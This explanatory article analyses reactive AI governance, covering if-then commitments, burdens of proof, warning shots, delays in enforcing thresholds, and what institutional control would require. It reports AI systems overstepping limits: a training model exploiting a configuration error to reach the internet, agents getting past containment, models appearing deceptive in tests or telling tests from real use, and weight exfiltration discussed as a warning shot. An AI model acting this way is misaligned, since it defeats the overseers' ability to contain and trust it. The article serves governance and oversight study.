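# Reactive AI governance and human control over AI development

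## How frontier AI is developed and what makes a rule reactive

Reactive AI governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence that lets developers build more capable systems by default. They must hold back only after someone has shown a harm or a system has crossed a stated danger level. Most existing rules for advanced AI work this way. The dispute over them concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics say reactive rules let those companies decide how fast to develop AI. Defenders answer that nobody can sensibly regulate a danger before knowing what it is. Rules can apply at several stages of a model's development, so understanding the dispute requires a rough idea of how companies build one.

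### From chips to release

Developing a frontier model starts with obtaining chips. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether a company owns or rents its chips, its executives and investors decide how much to spend. Governments are involved mainly through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign buyers.

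People in the field call this resource compute. The word is loose. It can mean the chips, the speed at which they calculate, or the total calculation that a model has consumed, and a compute threshold for training refers to the total. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. To get the total for a training run, multiply the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

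100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These round numbers do not come from any real company. A developer can calculate such a figure before training begins, which is much of its appeal to regulators.

During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, its "weights", when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. The company decides how far to push this stage, and developers have not agreed on a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for one in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under his proposal,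 developers would exceed these limits only once they understood their models well enough. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, also proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

Post-training turns the base model into something usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. This is a problem for any rule that uses the size of a pretraining run as a proxy for danger, because that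 size doesn't reflect these gains.

The company also decides who tests the model. Its own staff do, and outsiders can if the company lets them. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would examine its models and safeguards on site. Outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's are usually called embedded evaluators. Altman had promised that level of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

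The next stage is internal use, when the company uses the model itself before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps decisions about deployment safeguards within the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, top management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

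Outsiders see little of how developers use AI internally, and one worry about that use is recursive self-improvement. This means AI doing the work of building more capable AI, which then does that work better, and it can happen without a model being released. A model that helps its makers write code faster is a weak form, and a loop in which each model designs its successor with hardly any human help would be a strong one. Bengio and colleagues name AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030.

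Release is the step the public notices. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can make the model "open-weight" by publishing them for anyone to download. If it keeps them private, it can still patch, restrict or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. The company again makes the choice, though that choice now carries legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles model reporting, security and incident response under Californian and European rules, and some of those duties depend on compute thresholds.

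### When each kind of rule acts

Lawyers usually sort rules by whether they apply before a harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes licensing, compulsory testing before release and restrictions on capabilities as *ex ante*, and incident reports and takedown orders as *ex post*. This sorting leaves out whether the developer may keep building in the meantime, which is the central issue in the present dispute. A rule can apply before any harm and still be reactive in the sense that it lets development continue.

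Liability applies after harm has occurred, when someone injured by an AI system sues and a court may order the company to pay. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also prevents some harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. How much it prevents presumably depends on whether victims can prove that the AI system caused their injury and whether the company could afford to pay damages.

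Incident reports and recalls happen after a model is released. In an incident report, the company tells an authority that something has gone wrong. In a recall, the authority orders the model off the market. Both require a model in use and a sign of trouble, but neither requires an injured person to sue.

If-then commitments take effect after a capability appears. The developer promises that if a model reaches a named capability, it will have named safeguards in place or stop work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies share several elements, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests, which can take place during training, before deployment or after it. At the first of OpenAI's two levels, "High," the company will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the second, "Critical," it must also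 have safeguards during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This capability triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards.

Lawyers would class an if-then commitment as preventive, since its safeguards are supposed to arrive before anyone gets hurt. It is still reactive in the sense that it doesn't restrict the company until a test comes back positive, and until then the default is to keep building. Licensing reverses that default by requiring the developer to get an authority's permission before a given step, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

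Suppose a company starts pretraining a model called Heron in March. By August, midway through post-training, Heron can break into well-defended computer networks on its own. The company's engineers begin using it in September, and the company starts selling it in December. In February, criminals use it to shut down a group of hospitals.

| Rule | What sets it off | When it acts on Heron |
|---|---|---|
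| Licence to train | The plan to train | Before March |
| Licence for internal use | The plan to use it in-house | Before September |
| Licence to release | The plan to sell it | Before December |
| If-then commitment | A test that detects the hacking ability | August at the earliest |
| Incident report or recall | Trouble in public use | February |
| Liability | An injury and a lawsuit | After February, with judgment perhaps years later |

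If the company tests Heron only before release, its if-then commitment won't take effect until December, after three months of internal use. If Heron behaves differently during tests, the commitment may never be triggered, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A licensing authority would have the same problem because it would rely on similar tests. And if Heron had turned out to be harmless, a licence requirement might have delayed useful work for months without preventing any harm.

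Curl and Rozenshtein expect a workable regime to need both preventive and responsive rules, and think the choice between them should depend on the harm. Preventive rules are more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to help. But they require someone to predict the harm, and AI has so many uses that they can easily restrict harmless ones too. Responsive rules let a society learn from what actually goes wrong, but people are harmed in the process. Developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under responsive rules the victims pay first and then try to recover the money.

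### Who has to prove what

These defaults differ largely in who bears the burden of proof, meaning whether the developer must show that a system is safe enough or someone else must show that it is dangerous. The burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models. In a typical lawsuit, the hospitals would have to show that Heron caused their losses. In a typical recall, the authority would have to show that Heron is dangerous. Under licensing, the company has to show that Heron is safe enough, so an unclear test result counts against the company.

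Developers hold most of the information about how they train, safeguard and test their most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to withhold it to protect trade secrets. Outsiders therefore face a heavier burden under a reactive rule, because the people who must prove the danger often have the least access to the evidence.

If-then commitments can split the burden of proof, so that doubt about a model's safety is enough to trigger extra safeguards but not to stop its release. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards without waiting for proof, then released the models.

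OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. The requirement would shift the burden of proof to developers. It would not settle who judges whether they have met it, and the burden would mean little if developers judged their own safety cases.

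### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Law changes more slowly than technology, a mismatch that scholars call the pacing problem. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, credit the idea to work by David Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that an international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years to write. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that rate held, complexity would grow between 100-fold and 400-fold in the time it took to write the standard, though the estimate measures benchmark tasks, not danger.

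Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Laws can still be slow to take effect. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 but then delayed its start until at least June 2026. The pacing problem also affects licensing, since a licensing statute with today's tests written into it would become outdated too. But while the law catches up, development continues under a reactive rule, whereas it has to wait under a licence.

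A faster legislature would still face the difficulty that Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. The pollution is now obvious, but changing the car also requires changing the technologies that have grown up around it. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for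 conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Collingridge thought that predicting a technology's consequences was hopeless but controlling it was not, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage and is easy to undo. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is about as bad a decision as a developer can make, and selling access from its own servers is a better one. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing about a technology cannot tell how much to spend on correctability. He thinks people can foresee some, but not all, of the consequences of most technologies. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. If-then commitments depend on this partial foresight, since a test must reveal a dangerous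 capability while there is still time to act on it.

History gives the bet some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes rules that were "stuck in catch-up mode" but did catch up. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up. They could do this because they understood how pollutants travel and what they do. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but both became very safe, partly because the risk was concentrated in a limited number of facilities with competent operators and several layers of protection. The article finds that risks are hardest to control when the cause of harm is newly identified or the technology is a diffuse, weakly defined capability.

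Frontier AI seems to combine the two patterns. The potential capabilities of a general-purpose model are extremely diffuse, but the largest training runs need enormous concentrations of chips, which makes them more like reactors than cars. The article also cautions that allowing harm and cleaning up afterwards, as in its success stories, works only where nature can absorb the damage without sudden or irreversible collapse in the meantime.

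## The argument that reactive rules leave the pace to developers

Regulators could let dirty cars onto the road and clean them up later because the damage was slow and mostly reversible. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium* (2024), argue that advanced AI will give nobody that kind of second chance. They wrote for readers with no technical background. In their account, companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence, which could do any task a person can do on a computer. Such a system would soon improve itself far beyond human abilities, and people would then be powerless to control it. The authors use the name "reactive framework" for the rules that AI companies favour and governments tend to support. Put as premises, their case against those rules runs roughly as follows:

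1. Developers of dangerous technologies normally have to show that their work is safe. Reactive rules reverse this burden of proof.
2. Reactive rules count on a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, to make governments and companies coordinate.
3. People dispute a danger threshold most fiercely just when an AI system reaches it.
4. The companies that write the thresholds can also amend them.
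5. No government enforces them.
6. AI therefore advances, by default, at its developers' speed.

A reader disputes most of these claims in a long reply posted under the announcement of *The Compendium*. The reader also hopes that humanity will agree not to build godlike AI without enormous assurances of safety, so the disagreement is mainly about whether reactive rules are as bad as *The Compendium* claims.

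### Are the rules reactive at all?

The reader's main objection is to the word "reactive". The reader considers if-then commitments such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) proactive, because they set their danger levels before any model reaches them and can apply before anyone is hurt.

Leahy and colleagues overstate their case when they describe these policies as waiting for harm, and they overstate how unusual waiting is, since liability law often acts only after an injury. But the policies don't require a company to show that a model is safe before a test comes back positive, or in areas the tests don't cover. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals on extinction risk from AI, would require companies to demonstrate safety by verifiable criteria before developing critical systems, as companies in other high-risk sectors do. Regulators would not have to demonstrate danger.

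Advocates of if-then commitments deliberately chose the opposite default. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, presents them as a way to prepare for AI's risks "without unnecessarily slowing" new technology. There are reasonable arguments for this default. *Rules for Robots* borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, to describe regulators who act before anyone has established whether there is a problem or what it is. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, object that precaution gives a government little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Some defenders of conditional rules add that stopping too early is bad for safety. In their view, a pause in 2023 would have denied researchers the chance to learn from more capable models while preventing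 almost no catastrophic risk.

Reversing the burden of proof partly answers Winter and Bullock's objection, since the developer, who knows the system best, would have to work out what might go wrong. But the developer would also need to know what counts as proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a proposed US federal framework, finds no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without such methods, a regulator who demanded proof of safety would have to either refuse nearly everything or accept whatever evidence the developer offered. The argument is therefore right about where reactive rules place the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that reversing it would work today.

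### Waiting for a warning shot

The reader had never seen anyone state the assumption that a warning shot would lead to coordination, and pointed out that AI companies had already held plenty of discussions with the US government without a warning shot. Company policies don't formally depend on one, since their tests are supposed to detect danger before a disaster, but a commitment binds only the company that made it. After a positive test, someone still has to persuade competitors and governments to act. A *Compendium* co-author argued in the same discussion that most of what must follow "we detect the dangerous thing" would require government intervention on a far larger scale.

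Others state the assumption openly. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model copying its own weights out of a company's control would be enough, but worries that this might happen too late. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, examine how a crisis could lead to global coordination. The precedents are mixed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026).

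That analysis sets eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event has to be likely and has to happen early enough to leave time for a response. People have to feel its effects over a short period, find it surprising, blame AI for it, and turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it. Finally, a workable policy has to be ready. The analysis applies all but the last condition to several scenarios.

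| Event | Why it might persuade people | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | It would be deadly, sudden and unexpected | Investigators might never connect it to AI, and governments would want AI's help against it |
| AI in military command | Military leaders would see its power firsthand | It arrives gradually and mostly in secret, and armies find it useful |
| Armed robots used against people | The images would be shocking | People may get used to it by degrees, or blame the police and the manufacturers |
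| AI-written software that makes drones far deadlier | It could alarm defence officials | They may respond by investing more in AI |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | It would disrupt daily life, and AI's role could be fairly easy to detect | People already expect such attacks, and companies will offer AI as the defence |

Attribution is especially difficult for a pandemic. Nobody has settled the origin of COVID-19 or where the 1918 flu began. An AI company might have records of the conversations that helped someone design a pathogen, but it might have deleted them or prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models.

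Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, but the public reaction is hard to predict. In 2021 attackers broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They didn't touch the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Petrol queues and panic buying followed. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

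The authors conclude that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will produce an adequate response. However, their grades are rough judgements, and they already favour an immediate halt to frontier development. Their standard for success is also strict. If a cyberattack led governments to require independent testing but the public still wanted more AI, the authors would presumably count it as a failed warning shot, while a defender of reactive rules would say the system had worked. They accept that effective governance might come from many smaller steps.

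The danger also might not come as a single event. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, "might not announce itself" until it is too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control borrows Hemingway's description of going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." By the time the sudden part comes, hospitals and banks might depend on the systems a government wants to switch off. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which researches ways to restrain advanced AI, warns that governments may lose the ability to slow or stop development even if they want to.

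If a crisis comes, a lot depends on what governments have prepared. Chatham House, the British policy institute that published the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, finds that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. It recommends drafting treaties and setting up diplomatic back-channels in advance. AI agents have already got past measures meant to contain them, in something like a small warning shot. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, responded that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, more visibility into internal use and well-defined government response capabilities before the next major incident. Even mandatory reporting can miss relevant events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident that might escape the Act's reporting duty because it caused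 no physical damage, although the European Commission has interpreted the duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches.

The premise is therefore too broad. A company can follow its own policy without a warning shot, but a reactive framework that relies on other companies and governments to join in seems to need one, or at least a test result that they find as convincing as a disaster.

### Thresholds in dispute

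A test result might not convince people that a system is dangerous. Leahy and colleagues worry about thresholds because of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. They expect people to explain away signs of danger in the same way, and give the example of o1, an OpenAI model whose reported deception many people questioned. A commenter objected that the sceptics had a good reason, because the evaluators were testing the model's capabilities and had induced the deception themselves. Leahy and colleagues agreed to review the evidence.

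The commenter may well be right about o1, but the exchange shows how hard it would be to apply a threshold such as "the model deceives its developers". People would have to decide whether induced deception counts, and a company that has to stop or buy costly safeguards when it reaches the threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached it.

One way to look for this problem is to write if-then commitments retroactively, by asking what a cautious person in 2020 would have accepted as grounds for a pause and checking whether it has happened. One plausible answer is AI that appears deceptive or misaligned, or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this in tests, and development continued. Supporters of this approach want companies to honour the commitments they would have made, by pausing until safety researchers at least agree on which safeguards are needed.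 They accept that people could dispute whether AI really reached each milestone, but think a company should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous.

Nobody made these commitments in 2020, so no company broke them. A defender could also say that the imaginary author of 2020 would have been wrong, since models showed deceptive behaviour in tests and no catastrophe followed. This reply is reasonable, but if people treat every threshold crossed without disaster as evidence that it was too low, they will keep raising thresholds until one is too high, and they will find out which one only by crossing it.

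The long reply under *The Compendium* was more hopeful. Its author would have found the argument about contested thresholds convincing before ChatGPT, but thought that by 2024 the US government was taking AI capabilities almost seriously enough. OpenAI also provided a clear counterexample in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and didn't explain the result away. Under the company's policy, though, that level called for stronger safeguards, which are much easier to accept than a halt.

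Disputes are probably worse where the concept is vague. It is much harder to say when AI research has become "self-improving" than to see whether a model has broken into a test network. The federal framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology leaves such measures for a government body to develop later with the companies it would be measuring. That would give the companies influence over the threshold before anyone reaches it. The premise is therefore true as a tendency, and it is most serious for the capabilities that critics fear most.

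### Who can change the rules

Leahy and colleagues complain that companies can amend their own frameworks as they see fit. METR also notes that developers may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and refine their tests. The long reply defends the practice. It argues that if Anthropic is reasonable, the company should change its policy when it learns what works, so that any later law can copy a sensible version.

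That defence doesn't work as well for changes made in response to competition as it does for changes made in response to evidence about safety. In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy, saying that it had learned a great deal about the benefits and shortcomings of the earlier ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts among the abandoned commitments a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

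Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and supported the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had written that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also confirms that the company could remove the stopping point and that competition gave it a reason to do so.

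The reader agreed with Leahy and colleagues that the lack of any roadmap for governments was bad. The claim that no state enforces anything is less true now that California and the European Union impose legal duties on frontier developers. Defenders of if-then commitments take some credit for these laws, arguing that companies were already used to testing for dangerous capabilities and matching their safeguards to the results. Some critics respond that nobody has worked out how a positive test would trigger a government decision. Duties to report incidents or secure a model also don't limit how fast a developer may build the next one.

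### Whose speed is it?

*The Compendium* also claims that the barrier to entry in AI is low and falling quickly. The reader disagreed, because reaching the frontier takes ever greater resources and only the cost of matching an existing capability falls. Leahy and colleagues cite an estimate by the investor Paul Graham that the price of training to a given performance had dropped 100-fold in each of two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $10,000 two years later, which the reader found hard to believe. The reader thought the riskiest time was when a capability first appears, before anyone has experience dealing with it.

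If the reader is right about costs, a handful of rich companies determine how fast the frontier moves. That supports the conclusion of *The Compendium*, though it also means a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Later, cheap imitation limits how long a rule for the leading companies can keep others from getting a dangerous capability.

Under reactive rules, competition among developers largely sets the pace, so "the developers' speed" is not necessarily the speed each developer wants. The AI Daily Brief reported on a letter that drew over 1,100 signatures after circulating among staff at frontier companies. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". Each of their companies could slow its own work but not that of its rivals.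 The people who run the companies may dislike the resulting pace, and outsiders have even less say in it.

### What a delay costs

Even an honest company and a determined government need time to act on a threshold. Someone has to detect that a model has reached it, someone has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. Call the total delay L months, and suppose that capability doubles every D months. If development continues in the meantime, then

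capability at the moment of action = threshold × 2^(L/D)

The imaginary model Heron learned to break into well-defended networks in August. Suppose the company tests it only before release in December, four months later. An authority then takes three months to decide on a halt and three more to make the company comply, so L is 10. If D is 4, then when the halt takes effect in June, the company's newest model is 2^(10/4), or about 5.7, times as capable as the threshold allowed.

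These numbers are illustrative. The seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues cite for software tasks would give a factor of 2.7 instead, and the pace may have changed since that estimate. A model that can complete tasks 2.7 times as complex might be no more dangerous, or it might be the first model able to do something catastrophic.

| Delay (L) | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
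|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 36 months | 512 | 35 | 8 |

The bottom row is for a government that starts building an authority only after the threshold has passed. A figure like 512 is only illustrative, but the row shows why Winter and Bullock think society cannot wait for transformative AI before preparing to govern it. They expect the necessary institutions to take years to build.

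Recursive self-improvement would make matters worse, because D would shrink during the delay. If capability doubled every four months for the first five months and every two months for the next five, it would grow by a factor of about 13 over the ten months instead of 5.7.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the company had to suspend work as soon as a test came back positive, and could resume only after satisfying the authority. Capability would not grow during the six months of deciding and enforcing, so only the four months before detection would count, and the factor would fall from 5.7 to 2.

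A conditional rule can still work if its threshold is far enough below the intolerable level of capability to allow for the delay. With a delay (L) of 10 months and a doubling time (D) of 4 months, the threshold would be about 18% of the intolerable level. But nobody knows D in advance. A regulator who expected capability to double every seven months would set the threshold at 37%. If capability actually doubled every four months, the halt would take effect at about twice the intolerable level. A careful regulator would therefore set the threshold lower still, to leave a margin for error.

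Early thresholds stop some models that would never have become dangerous, which is what critics of "Ready! Fire! Aim!" object to. Reducing L is less restrictive. Winter and Bullock propose that governments build strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers and good access to information, which they believe would place only a negligible burden on AI companies. This would not slow development by itself, but it would let a government respond faster and set its thresholds closer to the real danger.

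Someone other than the developer must also have the authority to enforce the threshold. A developer that enforces its own threshold stands to lose from stopping, helps decide whether the test was positive, and can rewrite the rule. An outside enforcer avoids these conflicts only if it can see what happens before release. If an independent examiner had been testing Heron inside the company in August, with the power to suspend work immediately, the delay might have been a few weeks instead of ten months.

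## What control over AI development would require

An outside examiner with the power to suspend work on Heron would have had some control over it. People also use "control" for much weaker arrangements, including ones in which an outsider may only look and comment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly, as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to use that capacity when they should have.

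By this definition, a researcher doesn't have control if they discover in August that Heron can break into networks but can only write a memo about it. Neither does a minister who can order a recall only after the hospitals have shut down. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be corrected afterward, so control over them has to come beforehand.

### Stopping a machine and deciding to stop it

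Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Most discussion of "losing control" of AI concerns technical control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, defines loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

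OpenAI's Control Room, a central system that tracks the models running in its research, is a good example of a technical stop. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give that order. On September 20, 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and strengthened its defences. The pause shows that the company also had some institutional control, at least over its own work and when the evidence was clear. It is less clear whether anyone would order a pause on ambiguous evidence a week before a launch.

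Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the institutional side gets too little attention. They see an earlier break-in by OpenAI's agents as a failure of corporate oversight, and object that the UN panel treated it primarily as a failure to align the models. The objection is a little unfair, because the panel also concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The two diagnoses are compatible, since the agents did things that nobody had told them to do in an environment that people had failed to secure.

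A company may also have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation in this position. If a hospital came to rely on Heron for its pharmacy, records and staff rota, its managers might leave Heron running even after they had stopped trusting it. The same paper argues that people don't need to approve every action to stay in control. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of this control, as long as people can still constrain the system when conditions change.

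### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who takes responsibility for going ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

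One proposal would require the power to actually stop AI development, so a right to recommend a delay wouldn't count. It is modeled on a rocket launch, where the flight director asks each station in turn and any one of them can hold the rocket by saying "no-go," without having to win an argument first.

An answer must contain four things: a named owner, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stopping mechanism may say so.

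Suppose Heron's maker says that its leadership takes safety extremely seriously and can pause any model at any time. That answer contains none of the four. A better answer would be that Ingrid Holm, the head of research operations, has been able to stop any training run since March 1. The company could add that staff have since recorded 60 major decisions, challenged 11 and changed 4, and that in June an outside examiner watched Holm stop a run, which took 20 minutes.

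These invented figures could still describe a badly run company. Frequent stops might mean that supervisors are vigilant or that the work reaching them is poor, so Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could also inflate that number by recording trivial challenges and accepting them all. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

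Naming the person responsible for a decision can also distort it, because someone with too much to lose will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. The proposal tries to avoid this by judging how the person reached the decision instead of how it turned out. Reviewers would check whether Holm disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing.

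Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took part in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what an overseer needs: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. A broken stop button gives someone only a "pseudo-option". Holm might know exactly what Heron can do and have a working stop button, but not press it because her bonus depends on a December launch.

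### Time to build and time to check

The question about AI building AI is the hardest to answer with a name and a date. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two durations, which they call "clocks", for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The reviewers establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. Rosenbacke and colleagues avoid calling the second clock "time to understand" because understanding, unlike the review, may never be complete.

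If a company moves on to its next AI model before anyone has adequately assessed the last generation's important uncertainties, incidents and new capabilities, it builds up "review debt". For example, a company might take nine months to build a model called Heron and six to check it, then six months to build its successor, Egret, and eight to check it. A simplified measure of the debt is the number of review questions still open when the company starts training the next model.

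| | Heron | Egret |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 9 months (March to December) | 6 months (January to July) |
| Time to check | 6 months (December to June) | 8 months (July to March) |
| Questions in the review | 20 | 25 |
| Training of the next model starts | January | August |
| Questions answered by then | 4 | 3 |
| Questions left over from the previous model | 0 | 3 |
| Review debt | 16 | 25 |

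Checking Heron takes less time than building it, but the company still builds up a debt of unanswered questions because it starts training Egret only a month into Heron's review, with 16 of the 20 questions still open. The debt depends on when the next step begins, which the building and checking times don't measure. In June the reviewers finish with Heron, leaving three questions they cannot answer. By the time the company starts its third model in August, 25 questions are open.

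Counting questions gives each one equal weight, but one question about whether Heron can copy itself out of the company's servers might matter more than twenty about its grammar. For similar reasons, Rosenbacke and colleagues don't regard any ratio between the clocks as a danger line, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They see the clocks as a warning sign and want each company to publish a separate rule saying what reviewers must complete before the next major step.

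Suppose Heron's maker had promised not to train Egret until the reviewers had answered six questions about hacking and self-copying, and that answering them had taken four months. The rule would have delayed Egret's training by three months, from January to April, without making the company wait for the whole review. OpenAI's proposed requirement for safety documentation would work similarly, but would apply in the middle of a model's training.

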